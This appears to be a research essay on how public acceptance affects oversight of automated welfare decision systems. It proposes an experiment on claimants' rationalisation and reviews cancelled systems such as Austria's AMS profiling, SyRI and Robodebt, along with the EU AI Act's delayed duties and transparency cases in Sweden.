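A third of participants would learn nothing about the system's status, as a baseline. If claimants approve of the system more when told it is final than when told nothing, they are rationalising. If they approve of it less when told it is still open than when told nothing, they are resisting the open decision. Without the baseline, the researchers could see that approval differed between the final and open versions, but not which version had caused the difference.

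Before reading the description, participants would say whether they had heard of such systems, how far they trust the agency, and whether they think most claimants deserve help. The researchers could run the experiment once with software that calculates payments and once with software that looks for fraud. If approval depends on views of claimants, those views should predict it much better for the fraud software. Participants would also estimate the system's chances with and without mass objections, to check that the word "final" made them think objections were useless.

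The question about approval should come before the question about inevitability. MAGIC Lab's *Rationalization*, a page from Laurin's research group, explains that people find it harder to rationalise when they can catch themselves doing it. Someone who has just written that a system is unstoppable may notice that they are about to call it good for that reason.

The experiment would have to be far larger than those of 2012. If ratings varied as much as in the British study by Dong and colleagues (a standard deviation of about 29 points on a 100-point scale) and finality raised claimants' approval by 5.7 points more than non-claimants', the researchers would need about 800 people in each combination of version and claimant status for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Across the three versions, that makes about 4,800 people, half of them claimants.

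Avoiding deception is harder than recruiting enough participants. Researchers can't falsely tell benefit recipients that software will certainly decide their next claim, and an invented country would remove the personal stake on which the theory depends. One solution is to use a real plan that the government has adopted but parliament could still change. Half of the participants would read about the adoption and half about parliament's power to change the plan, and both texts would be true. The difference between "final" and "open" would be weaker than in an invented case, so the study would need even more participants.

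Researchers could also study an agency that introduces its software region by region. They could ask claimants the same questions shortly before and after the starting date in each region, and compare them with claimants in regions where nothing had changed yet, to account for changes in opinion of AI in general. They should ask again a year later, when some claimants would have received a decision from the system, to find out whether those who had wrongly lost money accepted the system as easily as the rest.

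## Have such systems been stopped, and by whom?

Governments have cancelled or paused dozens of automated decision systems, including some that had already sent bills to hundreds of thousands of people. These cases disprove the belief that nobody can prevent or remove such systems, but they don't show how likely any particular system is to be stopped. In the best-documented cases, judges, regulators or officials stopped the system, with little involvement from the wider public.

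### Counting cancelled systems

The largest collection of cases is in *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers from the Data Justice Lab identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry on the project, the team first searched for and listed cancelled systems, then studied some of them more closely, including systems for detecting fraud and for policing. Experts also shared information with the researchers.

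Agencies often had more than one reason for giving up a system. Some found the software did not work well enough. Others faced a lawsuit, critical press coverage, a protest or a bad official review. Parviainen, Koski and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, attribute the cancellations to the systems' failure to recognise people's differences and rights. This explanation fits the systems challenged in court better than those that agencies dropped because they worked poorly.

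The list cannot show what share of systems governments cancel, because nobody knows how many they have introduced. The 61 cancellations would be about one in ten if there were 600 systems, but one in a hundred if there were 6,000. A team searching for cancelled systems will find those that made the news, but an agency that quietly lets a software contract expire leaves little trace. The true number is therefore probably higher than 61, and the list probably contains too many scandals. Some of the paused systems may also have been restarted.

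In University of Southampton's *Governments’ use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, the researchers do not present their list as proof that public control works. They warn that governments are introducing such systems faster than they can put protections in place, and that the people affected have little say in whether they are used at all. Parviainen and colleagues similarly describe policymakers as eager to automate despite many failures. Both points support the belief that the technology will go on spreading. The Austrian case is a good test of a separate question, whether one agency's plan will survive.

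### How Austria's profiling model ended

The AMS began developing its profiling model in 2016, announced it in October 2018 and started testing it around the end of that year. Critics soon asked for details, and in reply to a campaign group, AMS (2019) gave the example of a 52-year-old graduate who loses his job after an illness and cannot return to his profession. A model that ignored his age and health would rate his chances as excellent, and the AMS thought he would not feel taken seriously. The Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, commissioned the critical study by Allhutter and colleagues, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

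The data protection authority opened a review on its own initiative in March 2020. On 16 August it ruled that, from 1 January 2021, the AMS could no longer use the model to calculate job seekers' chances unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, sets out the authority's two objections.

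The first objection was that the law on the AMS gave it tasks but did not authorise this kind of processing. The authority argued that a forecast creates new information about a person, so the law had to mention it expressly. The second concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them seriously. The AMS's guidelines left the final decision to advisers. But the authority said that internal guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody outside could enforce them, so some advisers might simply adopt the score.

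The right-wing Freedom Party welcomed the ban. In a press release quoted in a question to the Austrian Parliament, its spokeswoman said the system would have sacrificed dignified, individual support to convenience. The party had held the ministry responsible for the AMS when the test began.

### Was it ever in regular use?

Accounts disagree on whether Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) stopped using its algorithm. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) suggests that a later ruling supports the "continued use" of the model, which implies that the AMS was still using it. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the AMS kept a voluntary pilot running until the courts had clarified the law.

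The official documents contradict both accounts. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, advisers would have had to use the model from 1 January 2021, but the ban came before that date. Shortly after the ban, the AMS told reporters that the test was still running. But on 6 November 2020 the labour minister told the Austrian Parliament (2020) that because of the ban the test could not continue until January. VOL.AT reports that Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, has since said that it had to delete everything connected with the model that autumn. In a later answer to the Austrian Parliament, the ministry said that the AMS had returned its guidelines to the wording they had before the model.

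The AMS tested the model on real job seekers for just under two years and never made it compulsory. Someone who registered as unemployed in 2019 could well have had a score, which explains why some accounts describe the system as in use.

The test was fairly cheap. It had cost roughly €560,000 by the end of 2020, according to figures in a question to the Austrian Parliament. This included about €360,000 for development and implementation since January 2019, €61,000 a year for maintenance and €76,000 for training. Kopf valued the whole project at about €2.5 million and said that the ban had destroyed almost all of that value.

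### Three rulings on a deleted system

The AMS challenged the ban, and the Federal Administrative Court annulled it on 18 December 2020, two weeks before the ban was due to take effect. The judges found that the law allowed the AMS to use these data to assess people's chances, and that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human involvement, whereas here the advisers decided. The authority appealed. The labour ministry told the Austrian Parliament in February 2021 that it could not assess whether to continue the model until the ruling was final.

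This took years, partly because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for a European judgment on SCHUFA, a German company that rates how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA had argued in effect that the banks made the decisions and it only supplied the scores. On 7 December 2023 the European Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank's action depends decisively on it.

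Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this to the AMS. It rejected the authority's first objection, because the law described the AMS's tasks and the permitted data clearly enough and did not have to mention the model. On the second objection, it overturned the lower court's reasoning. The judges wrote that an adviser's formal right to make the final decision did not settle the matter, because the score could still determine a job seeker's group. The lower court had not established how advisers were supposed to use the score or how much weight other information had. If the score was decisive, the AMS could use the model only if a law allowed automated decisions of this kind. The judges found no such permission in the law on the AMS, but left open whether another law gave it, because the lower court had not looked into it. They sent the case back for a new hearing.

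On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided for the AMS, this time after examining the advisers' role. PPC Land lists the safeguards that persuaded the court. Advisers had to interview job seekers before assessing their chances, they could correct the score, and the software could not overwrite a correction. Managers could see whether an adviser routinely accepted the result, and each office had someone to check doubtful scores. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt what a computer recommends, but the court found no indication that AMS advisers would have done so despite their instructions.

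This is limited evidence of how advisers behaved, because rules and training show what the AMS wanted its staff to do, and the system had been gone for five years. The most useful figure would be how often advisers in the test changed a job seeker's group. Researchers obtained the equivalent figure in Poland, where the same kind of safeguard existed on paper, and it was below 1%. The court could reasonably decide the case on the evidence before it, but its ruling does not show that human review works in a busy office.

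Eurofound reported that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal, but it appears not to have done so. As of late 2026, the ban is void and the model no longer exists. Kopf said the AMS would not revive the model because too much time had passed, and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old calculations.

The campaigners who had expected a ruling in favour of the AMS to bring the model back at once were wrong. The project ended mostly because of the delay caused by a ban that the courts later annulled. A temporary stop can evidently become final when an agency has to delete its work and the technology moves on in the meantime. The project's end does not mean that the courts upheld the objection to profiling, because the last ruling makes it easier for the AMS to introduce something similar.

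### Five other systems

From 2014, Polish labour offices used a computer-scored interview to sort every registered unemployed person into one of three profiles. The profile limited the help a person could get, and people in the third could get the least. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish group that campaigns on surveillance, investigated the scoring and published its criticism. The national ombudsman took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that the rules on what data to collect should have been in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation. The government could have asked parliament to pass such an act, but it abolished profiling, which the state audit office had also criticised. The scheme ended in June 2019.

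The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked personal records, including those on work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing, to identify people who might be committing fraud. Municipalities used it in a few poorer neighbourhoods. In Rotterdam, the mayor ended the local project in July 2019 after residents and the trade union federation FNV protested. Civil rights organisations and a national council representing benefit claimants sued the state, and the FNV joined the case. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed how the risk model worked, so neither the court nor the people the model flagged could check it. The government did not appeal.

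The judgment that stopped SyRI did not stop the Dutch state from linking data to look for fraud. In 2024 parliament passed a broader law, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on sharing data between public bodies to fight fraud and organised crime.

**Australia.** Robodebt did by far the most harm of the five schemes. From 2016, the benefits agency compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax office records. Where the figures differed and the person could not explain why, the system often spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would record her as earning A$500 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing, and the agency would demand money back.

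In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts this way against some 433,000 people. The department's own lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was not lawful. Individual claimants began to win at a tribunal in 2017, but the government did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants did not learn from them. Campaigners collected stories under the name "Not My Debt", and newspapers covered the scheme for years. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a test case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for a claimant, Deanna Amato. A royal commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in July 2023 after hearing evidence from families of people who had killed themselves.

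Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning for about a decade to choose which parents to investigate when they claimed benefit for staying home with a sick child. In 2018, the government's inspectorate for social insurance criticised the method for treating people unequally, but the agency disputed this and kept using it. In November 2024, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, published an analysis of data from the inspectorate. They found that the model was more likely to flag women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes, including those who had made no mistake. Amnesty International called for the agency to stop using the system. The Swedish data protection authority then examined it, and the agency stopped using it in 2025, before the authority had decided whether it was lawful.

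Amsterdam tried harder than any of the others to build a fair system. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look, and its developers left out traits such as nationality. When they found that an early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, they adjusted the training data. In a 2023 test on real applications, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation. A council of claimants and their advocates that advises the city had opposed the project from early on. The city executive ended the project in November 2023, and MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on it in detail in 2025.

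### Systems that outlasted their critics

Other agencies have kept systems in use despite similar criticism. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. In December 2024, the Guardian reported on an internal assessment, released to the Public Law Project, which found that the model treated people differently by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department kept the model, arguing that an official always made the final decision.

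France's family benefits fund has scored households for the risk of wrong payments since about 2010. In 2023, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published an analysis of the code, which showed that a low income and living on certain benefits raised the score. Fifteen organisations took the fund to France's highest administrative court in October 2024. Denmark's benefits payment agency rejected Amnesty's criticism of its fraud algorithms in November 2024.

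The AMS evidently remained interested in automation after losing its profiling system. In January 2024, while the profiling case was still open, it launched a careers chatbot, Berufsinfomat. Users quickly showed that the chatbot suggested different occupations to men and women, but the AMS kept it online. The comparison with profiling is loose, because the chatbot gives advice to anyone who asks and does not decide who gets a training place.

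These examples are as selective as the list of cancelled systems, because they all attracted critics with the skill to examine them. Systems that nobody has examined are probably the largest group, and most of them are presumably still in use.

### Who did the stopping?

| System | How far it had got | Prominent critics | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian profiling | Test on real clients | Digital rights groups, researchers, Chamber of Labour | Data protection authority |
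| Polish profiling | National use for five years | Panoptykon, ombudsman, state auditors | Government, after a constitutional ruling |
| SyRI | A few neighbourhoods | Civil rights groups, unions, claimants' council | Court |
| Robodebt | National use for three years | Claimants, legal aid lawyers, press | Government, days before losing in court |
| Swedish fraud model | National use for about a decade | Inspectorate, journalists, Amnesty | The agency, during a regulator's inquiry |
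| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Pilot lasting a few months | Claimants' council | City executive |

Courts played a part in four of the six cases, but they rarely ruled on what most critics cared about. The Austrian dispute was about legal authority and the adviser's role, the Polish ruling about where the government had written down its rules, and Robodebt failed because no law allowed the averaging. A government with a majority can often fix such faults by passing a law. The SyRI ruling came closest to addressing substance, but even there the main problem was secrecy.

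Unlike courts, regulators can act before anyone has brought a complaint. The Austrian authority did so, banning the system before it became compulsory. The Swedish authority stepped in only after journalists had published their findings, when the model was about ten years old. An earlier warning from the inspectorate, which could criticise the agency but not order it to stop, had changed little.

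Journalists and campaigners mostly found the facts that others then used. *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?* (Allhutter and Mager, 2021) reports that civil rights organisations protested against the Austrian model before the ban. This doesn't show that the protests caused the ban. The authority published legal reasons for it, but might not have looked at the AMS so closely without two years of public argument. The campaigners also cited the Polish and Dutch rulings when they demanded an end to the model, so a cancellation in one country can give people elsewhere a reason to think their own system can be cancelled too.

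Claimants had the most influence where they were given a formal role. Deanna Amato had a lawyer, the Dutch claimants' council could join a lawsuit, and Amsterdam's council had the right to advise the city. The Australians who won alone at the tribunal in 2017 had objections as valid as Amato's, but they got back only their own money and did not stop the system. Amato's case in 2019 was decisive because a ruling would have been public and binding on the government.

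The harm done before a system ended varied widely. Amsterdam ended its system while it was still a pilot, but Australia had to repay hundreds of thousands of people. Early testing probably makes a system easier to stop, but these six cases cannot establish that because they were chosen for having ended. Judging by the usual experience with old software, the British and French systems have become harder to remove with every year that officials have relied on them.

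### Did anyone ask the public?

None of the bodies that stopped these systems based its decision on an opinion survey. A court deciding whether a law authorises a data link does not need one. Amsterdam consulted a council of claimants, which offered arguments from people with direct experience but did not measure what residents or claimants in general thought. In Austria, the best-known figure is the number of signatures on the petition, which counts only people who object.

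Elections are a poor way to stop such systems. Australia's government won re-election in May 2019 while Robodebt was in full operation. The opposition promised a royal commission before it won in 2022, but voters had many other reasons to change the government. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model. Two months later, the prime minister's party came first again. Voters may have cared about the scandal but cared more about the pandemic.

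The cases show that a system can be stopped without a majority opposing it, or even without most people having heard of it. They can't show whether a system would have survived if more people had approved of it, because nobody measured approval at the right moment. In Sweden, the SOM survey collected replies between September and December 2024, and the story about the fraud model happened to appear in late November. Comparing answers from before and after the story might have shown whether the scandal changed anyone's mind. But most people return such a questionnaire in the first weeks, so there were probably too few late replies, and its questions were about income support, not the benefit in the news.

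## What does public acceptance do to public oversight?

Opinion surveys played no part in stopping the cancelled systems, but public attitudes may still affect public oversight. Public oversight here means the ways citizens, courts, regulators, parliaments and the press can examine, change or stop a system. A government may take favourable surveys as permission to go ahead. People who think a system is coming anyway may discuss only how to improve it. Others may see no point in complaining, which leaves courts and regulators without complaints to act on. Researchers have documented parts of each process, but none appears to have traced one from what citizens believed to what an agency or court did as a result.

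### Favourable surveys as permission

The gap between claimants and non-claimants showed that a survey average can hide what claimants think. It is much less certain that governments rely on such averages when deciding to automate.

The Dutch experience suggests that agencies may not need public approval to automate. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis on welfare in Rotterdam, describes how the state gave municipalities more responsibility for social policy in 2015 and expected them to do the work more cheaply. Consultants, companies, municipal innovation departments and welfare associations claimed that data warehouses, dashboards and predictive software would help. Public demand plays no part in this account. If the account is right, an agency that wants to automate benefits less from public approval than from public inattention.

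Surveys also show that people want AI to be controlled. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025, asking them to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, left control to governments or to companies, and applied nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. Their preference for government control over self-regulation by companies was about a quarter as large, and for AI in the workplace they had no clear preference between the two.

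The proposals covered workplaces, policing and warfare, so the results may not carry over to benefits. But the British survey on welfare AI also found that laws and regulation would make most people more comfortable. A minister who cites public support as a mandate for automation should therefore accept a mandate for strict rules as well, though nothing forces a minister to cite both findings.

In the seven-country experiment, people who expected AI to affect them personally put more weight on safety, much as claimants were warier of AI than non-claimants. Participants with high incomes, a good education and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others. Most ministers and senior officials belong to this second group, so their instincts may be a poor guide to what claimants want.

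Public acceptance may not last. In the British study by Dong and colleagues, even people who did not claim benefits expected to lose trust in a government that used a program they disliked.

### Talking about how and not whether

People who are sure that a system is coming have good reason to discuss its details, since they may be able to get a better appeals procedure but don't expect to stop the system. The danger is that nobody then asks whether the agency needs it. Kersing writes that Dutch municipalities came to treat governing through data as essential, and that the question of whether it was necessary and desirable "was passed over".

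This evidence is about officials and doesn't show that citizens' beliefs played any part. The municipalities had new duties and less money, which would have been reason enough to skip the question. Whoever organises a discussion also decides its subject, and an agency usually invites comments after it has approved a budget.

This can happen without anyone intending it, as it did in Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality of about 46,000 people. Since 2017, its software has decided the monthly repeat applications for income support, while caseworkers still handle first applications. Before the launch, the municipality held workshops for staff, partly so that they would feel involved. At one of them, staff took turns drawing the algorithm on a flip chart until it had a body, and a manager named it Ernst. The drawing helped them talk about something abstract, but by then the group was past asking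 whether to use an algorithm at all. Residents took no part in the development. The project leader and a caseworker said in 2018 that little had changed for applicants, who got a faster answer and often did not notice the automation.

Discussing the details of a system can also lead back to the question of whether to use it at all. For example, Amsterdam's attempts to make its fraud model fair gave the city reasons to drop it. This happened because the city measured the results and was prepared to stop.

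Parliaments can also reconsider automation after it has become routine. In 2019, Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax authority had no proper legal basis for its automated decisions. A law in force since May 2023 allows Finnish authorities to automate a decision only if it needs no individual judgement and the software follows rules people wrote in advance. This excludes systems that learn from past cases how to decide benefit claims.

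### Why so few people object

People who believe that objecting is useless presumably object less, but this is hard to show because people stay silent for many other reasons too.

In Michigan, the unemployment agency's software automatically accused people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these accusations and found no fraud in 93% of them. People had 30 days to appeal, but the agency sent many of the notices to online accounts that the recipients no longer used. Failing to appeal therefore did not necessarily mean that someone was resigned to the accusation, because they may not have seen it.

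The few studies of Dutch benefit recipients that Kersing reviews describe similar obstacles. Recipients often did not know that their municipality was collecting and using their data. When something went wrong, they frequently lacked the knowledge and money to challenge it. Many also distrusted the municipality, which might discourage complaints, but the studies do not separate the effect of distrust from that of the practical difficulties.

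Appeal results show that a decision can be wrong even when nobody challenges it. In Britain, claimants have for years won roughly two-thirds of the appeals about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, that tribunals decide at a hearing. Officials make the original decisions, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of software. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so those who did not appeal might not have won as often, but some of them surely would have won.

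When people do not appeal wrong decisions, a system also looks more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims and wrongly refuses 500 people. If 50 of them appeal and 35 win, the agency's records show 35 mistakes, an error rate of 0.35% instead of 5%. The agency could honestly report that tribunals had overturned very few of its decisions. Since people care a lot about accuracy when they see a figure for it, the low number of appeals could increase public support for the system.

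Few people respond to government consultations, but their responses can influence policy. In 2021, the British government proposed removing the data protection rule that limits decisions made entirely by software, as part of a consultation that received about 2,900 responses. Most respondents who commented on this proposal opposed it, and the government dropped it the next year. Anyone who didn't respond because the decision seemed settled would have been mistaken, although a later government did relax the rule.

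Recent EU consultations on AI illustrate who benefits from responding. The law that delayed the EU's rules on high-risk AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites consultations of "stakeholders" as one reason for the changes. It does not list them, but the problem it describes is the burden of compliance, which falls on the organisations that build and use AI. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came with a "targeted stakeholder consultation". A briefing from an Irish law firm, McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, suggested that organisations using AI in essential services might want to respond, but few benefit claimants get such briefings.

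None of this shows that a belief in inevitability keeps people from objecting, and the Austrian campaigners are a counterexample. A researcher could test the idea by asking people who have just been refused a benefit how likely their own appeal would be to succeed, and whether the agency ever changes its system because of complaints. Following them for a few months would show who appealed. Only the second question measures perceived inevitability, because the first is about the person's own case.

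### What the EU's AI Act requires

Some forms of oversight work even if most people approve of a system or have never heard of it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on anyone who develops or uses "high-risk" AI. According to McCann FitzGerald, this category includes systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services. It also includes systems for reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming them.

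An agency that uses such a system must monitor how it works, keep its logs and assign competent staff to oversee it. It must tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them and register that use in a public EU database. Before first using the system, the agency must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, identifying the groups likely to be affected, the harm they could suffer and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the regulator. A person who receives a decision with serious consequences can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

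Job-seeker profiling is harder to classify under the Act. The Act's employment heading covers recruitment and the management of workers, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Job seekers whom an employment office sorts into groups are neither applying to work there nor working there. Profiling is probably still high-risk if it decides who gets public support, such as a training place, but this depends on whether a court considers that support essential.

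An agency can't avoid the AI Act's high-risk category by leaving the final decision to an adviser. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that under the draft guidelines human involvement doesn't affect the classification, although high-risk systems must have it. Under the guidelines, software that recommends a course level for a student is high-risk even if a teacher decides, because a wrong recommendation can still harm the student. The Austrian employment service won its case under data protection law partly because advisers could overrule its model's score, but the model could still be high-risk under the AI Act, however often they did so.

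The Act leaves a larger gap for simple software. It applies to systems that infer something from data or encoded knowledge, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. Parviainen and colleagues report that most algorithmic systems in public services are rule-based and do not use machine learning. Trelleborg's software, which checks applicants' details against government registers, might well fall outside the Act, and so might a European version of Robodebt's income averaging.

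### The delay

The main duties for benefit systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI moved them to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the new law was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original start date.

Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The standards tell developers in detail how to meet the Act's requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The delay may therefore have kept agencies from taking on duties before anyone could explain them.

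Systems already in use get more time. The Act will cover them only if their design changes significantly after December 2027, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduces a benefits system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the main duties apply, while an identical system introduced a month later would have to meet them from the start. This gives agencies a reason to hurry, although few can buy and install software that quickly.

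Some of the EU AI Act already applies, including a ban since February 2025 on certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority treats people badly because of behaviour or traits unrelated to the matter being decided. The European Commission's guidance gives the example of a labour agency that scores unemployed people partly on unrelated information. An agency that used only work history and education would be unlikely to break this rule.

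### Impact assessments and registers

An impact assessment is only useful if its method reveals serious harm to a few people. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method the Commission published for EU-funded AI researchers. The researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately, on a four-level scale. They do not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights, so a severe risk to privacy stays visible even if every other risk is low. This method would suit welfare agencies, though they do not have to use it.

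The agency writes its own assessment, usually after it has decided to use the system. The Dutch government's assessment for algorithms, known as IAMA, deals with this by starting with the reasons for using an algorithm at all. But an agency that has already signed a contract is unlikely to give honest reasons if they could end the project.

Public registers list the algorithms an authority uses and say roughly what they do. Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht all had one by 2023, according to *Participatory AI in marginalized communities*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (el Moussaoui, 2023). The Hague and Utrecht published theirs as spreadsheets. Few claimants will open such a file, but a journalist or a claimants' organisation might, and one reader can be enough to start a court case. However, people who rely on a register will rarely notice if the authority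 has left out its most controversial system.

### The rules in Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its main rules on automated decisions come from data protection law, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed. Until February 2026, an organisation could let software alone make a significant decision about someone in only a few situations, for example when a law authorised it. Now it generally may, though stricter conditions still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human review it.

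These safeguards apply only when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. In the British benefits ministry's model for advance payments, for example, an official makes the final decision. If the official's involvement is meaningful, the claimant keeps ordinary appeal rights but does not get the new safeguards. If officials merely click "approve", the claimant should get the safeguards, but would first have to find out how the officials work.

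Government policy, though not law, requires central departments to publish a description of any algorithmic tool that influences decisions about the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in early 2025 that departments had published only 33 such descriptions.

Equality law has been more effective. Public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different ages, sexes, ethnic groups and so on. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not find that the software was biased. Claimants could use the same argument against a benefits system without proving discrimination, which usually requires the agency's data.

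### What the Trelleborg cases opened to view

Sweden has one of the world's oldest laws on access to official documents, dating from 1766, and two critics used it to examine Trelleborg's software. Fredrik Ramel, a radio journalist, asked for the source code. The municipality did not provide it, and the Danish company that wrote the software sent him back to the municipality. He took the matter to an administrative court of appeal, which ruled in February 2020 that the code was an official document and had to be released. The software had been made for the municipality, which owned it, and the court thought releasing the code would harm nobody.

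The ownership mattered because an agency that rents a standard product from a company might be able to refuse the same request to protect the company's business secrets. An agency that wants to keep its software private therefore has a reason to rent it.

Journalists at the newspaper Dagens Samhälle then requested the code too, and the municipality passed the request to the company. Nobody checked the files before they went out, and they contained names, personal identity numbers and details of elderly people's care at home. The code could have been released without exposing this information, but the careless release gave other authorities an argument for secrecy.

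Simon Vinge, chief economist of a trade union that represents social workers, asked in June 2018 for "meaningful information" about how the system reached decisions. Vinge, who later co-wrote *Algorithmic Rule*, wanted an explanation that people without programming skills could understand. The municipality showed him a short film. He then asked for pictures of what caseworkers saw on their screens. After waiting almost a year, he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen, who can criticise authorities but not overrule them. After that, he received a screenshot of the decision process. By autumn 2020, he had still not heard from the ombudsmen.

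A programmer can check in the code exactly which registers the software consults and what it does if the figures do not match. A social worker can follow the screenshot but can't verify it. Neither the code nor the screenshot shows how many people the system had wrongly refused, or why 450 residents stopped relying on income support in 2017, compared with about 168 five years earlier. The municipality attributed the increase to a broader programme to get people into work. Someone would have to ask these residents to find out whether some had given up applying.

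The municipality also said that its decisions were not fully automated, because a caseworker judged whether each applicant was available for work. Documents about the software could not show whether this judgement affected the outcome. The union also argued that the law did not let a municipality delegate such decisions to a computer. Sweden has since changed the law to let municipalities automate more decisions.

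The European Court of Justice later took a position close to Vinge's. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a credit check, it held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to an automated decision, and that a complicated formula is not enough. Only the person concerned has this right, so a journalist or trade union would still need access laws like Sweden's.

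### Asking the people concerned

Authorities can also ask claimants directly. What this achieves depends on whom they ask, about what, and whether the answer can be no.

| Who took part | What they discussed | Could they stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's claimants' council | The city's planned fraud model | No, but it could formally advise against it |
| Five benefit recipients in Rotterdam | Their treatment by the welfare department | No, they spoke to a council committee |
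| Two groups in community centres | Dilemmas in designing and judging algorithms | No, a student ran the sessions |
| 207 residents of Norway | Uses of AI in the public sector | No, they answered a survey before and after |

In December 2021, a committee of Rotterdam's city council discussed a "Black Book" of complaints about the benefits system and invited five recipients to speak. One of them, a Mrs Ceylan, whose speech opens Kersing's thesis, demanded that citizens be able to see everything the municipality knew about them. She described officials searching homes, down to the laundry basket, and suspected that they were doing something similar with data: "Who knows what they're doing digitally". The hearing cannot have caused the city to suspend its fraud-scoring model, which it had done earlier that year after outside criticism, but it gave councillors a recipient's own account of the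 system, which accuracy figures do not provide.

El Moussaoui tried to reach people who would never attend a committee meeting by holding discussions in community centres in marginalised neighbourhoods. The sessions explained algorithms with everyday examples, such as rating food and telling dogs from cats, and then moved on to dilemmas about how an algorithm should treat people. El Moussaoui concluded that participants offered perspectives that developers would otherwise miss. But few centres were willing to host a session, some participants had trouble with the language, and a single meeting left little time. With only two groups, the study can show that such discussions are possible but not what people in these neighbourhoods generally think. The questions were also about designing and evaluating algorithms, so participants who thought the city should not use one had less opportunity to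 say so.

A consultation that can only increase support for AI is a form of publicity, though an agency might see the Norwegian participants' growing support as a reason to hold more such events.

Amsterdam came closest to giving claimants a real say. But the city went ahead with its trial despite objections from the claimants' council, so the poor test results probably influenced the city more than the council's advice did. The objections may still have made the results easier to accept.

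There is a fair argument against giving claimants a veto, because taxpayers also have an interest in how an agency checks claims, and no other group can block the rules that apply to it. A weaker right would meet much of this objection. The authority could overrule a claimants' council but would have to publish its reasons before signing a contract. Councillors, journalists and courts could then see what claimants had objected to and whether anyone had answered them.

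### Leaving it to courts and regulators

Low public attention may be reasonable. People do not inspect restaurant kitchens or read bridge safety reports, because they pay inspectors to do it. People who give no thought to benefit software may similarly assume that courts, auditors and data protection authorities are watching it. On this view, the majority has delegated oversight, and judges and regulators are better at it than the public because they can demand documents and don't need to win votes. The cancelled systems partly support this argument, because most people played no part in stopping them.

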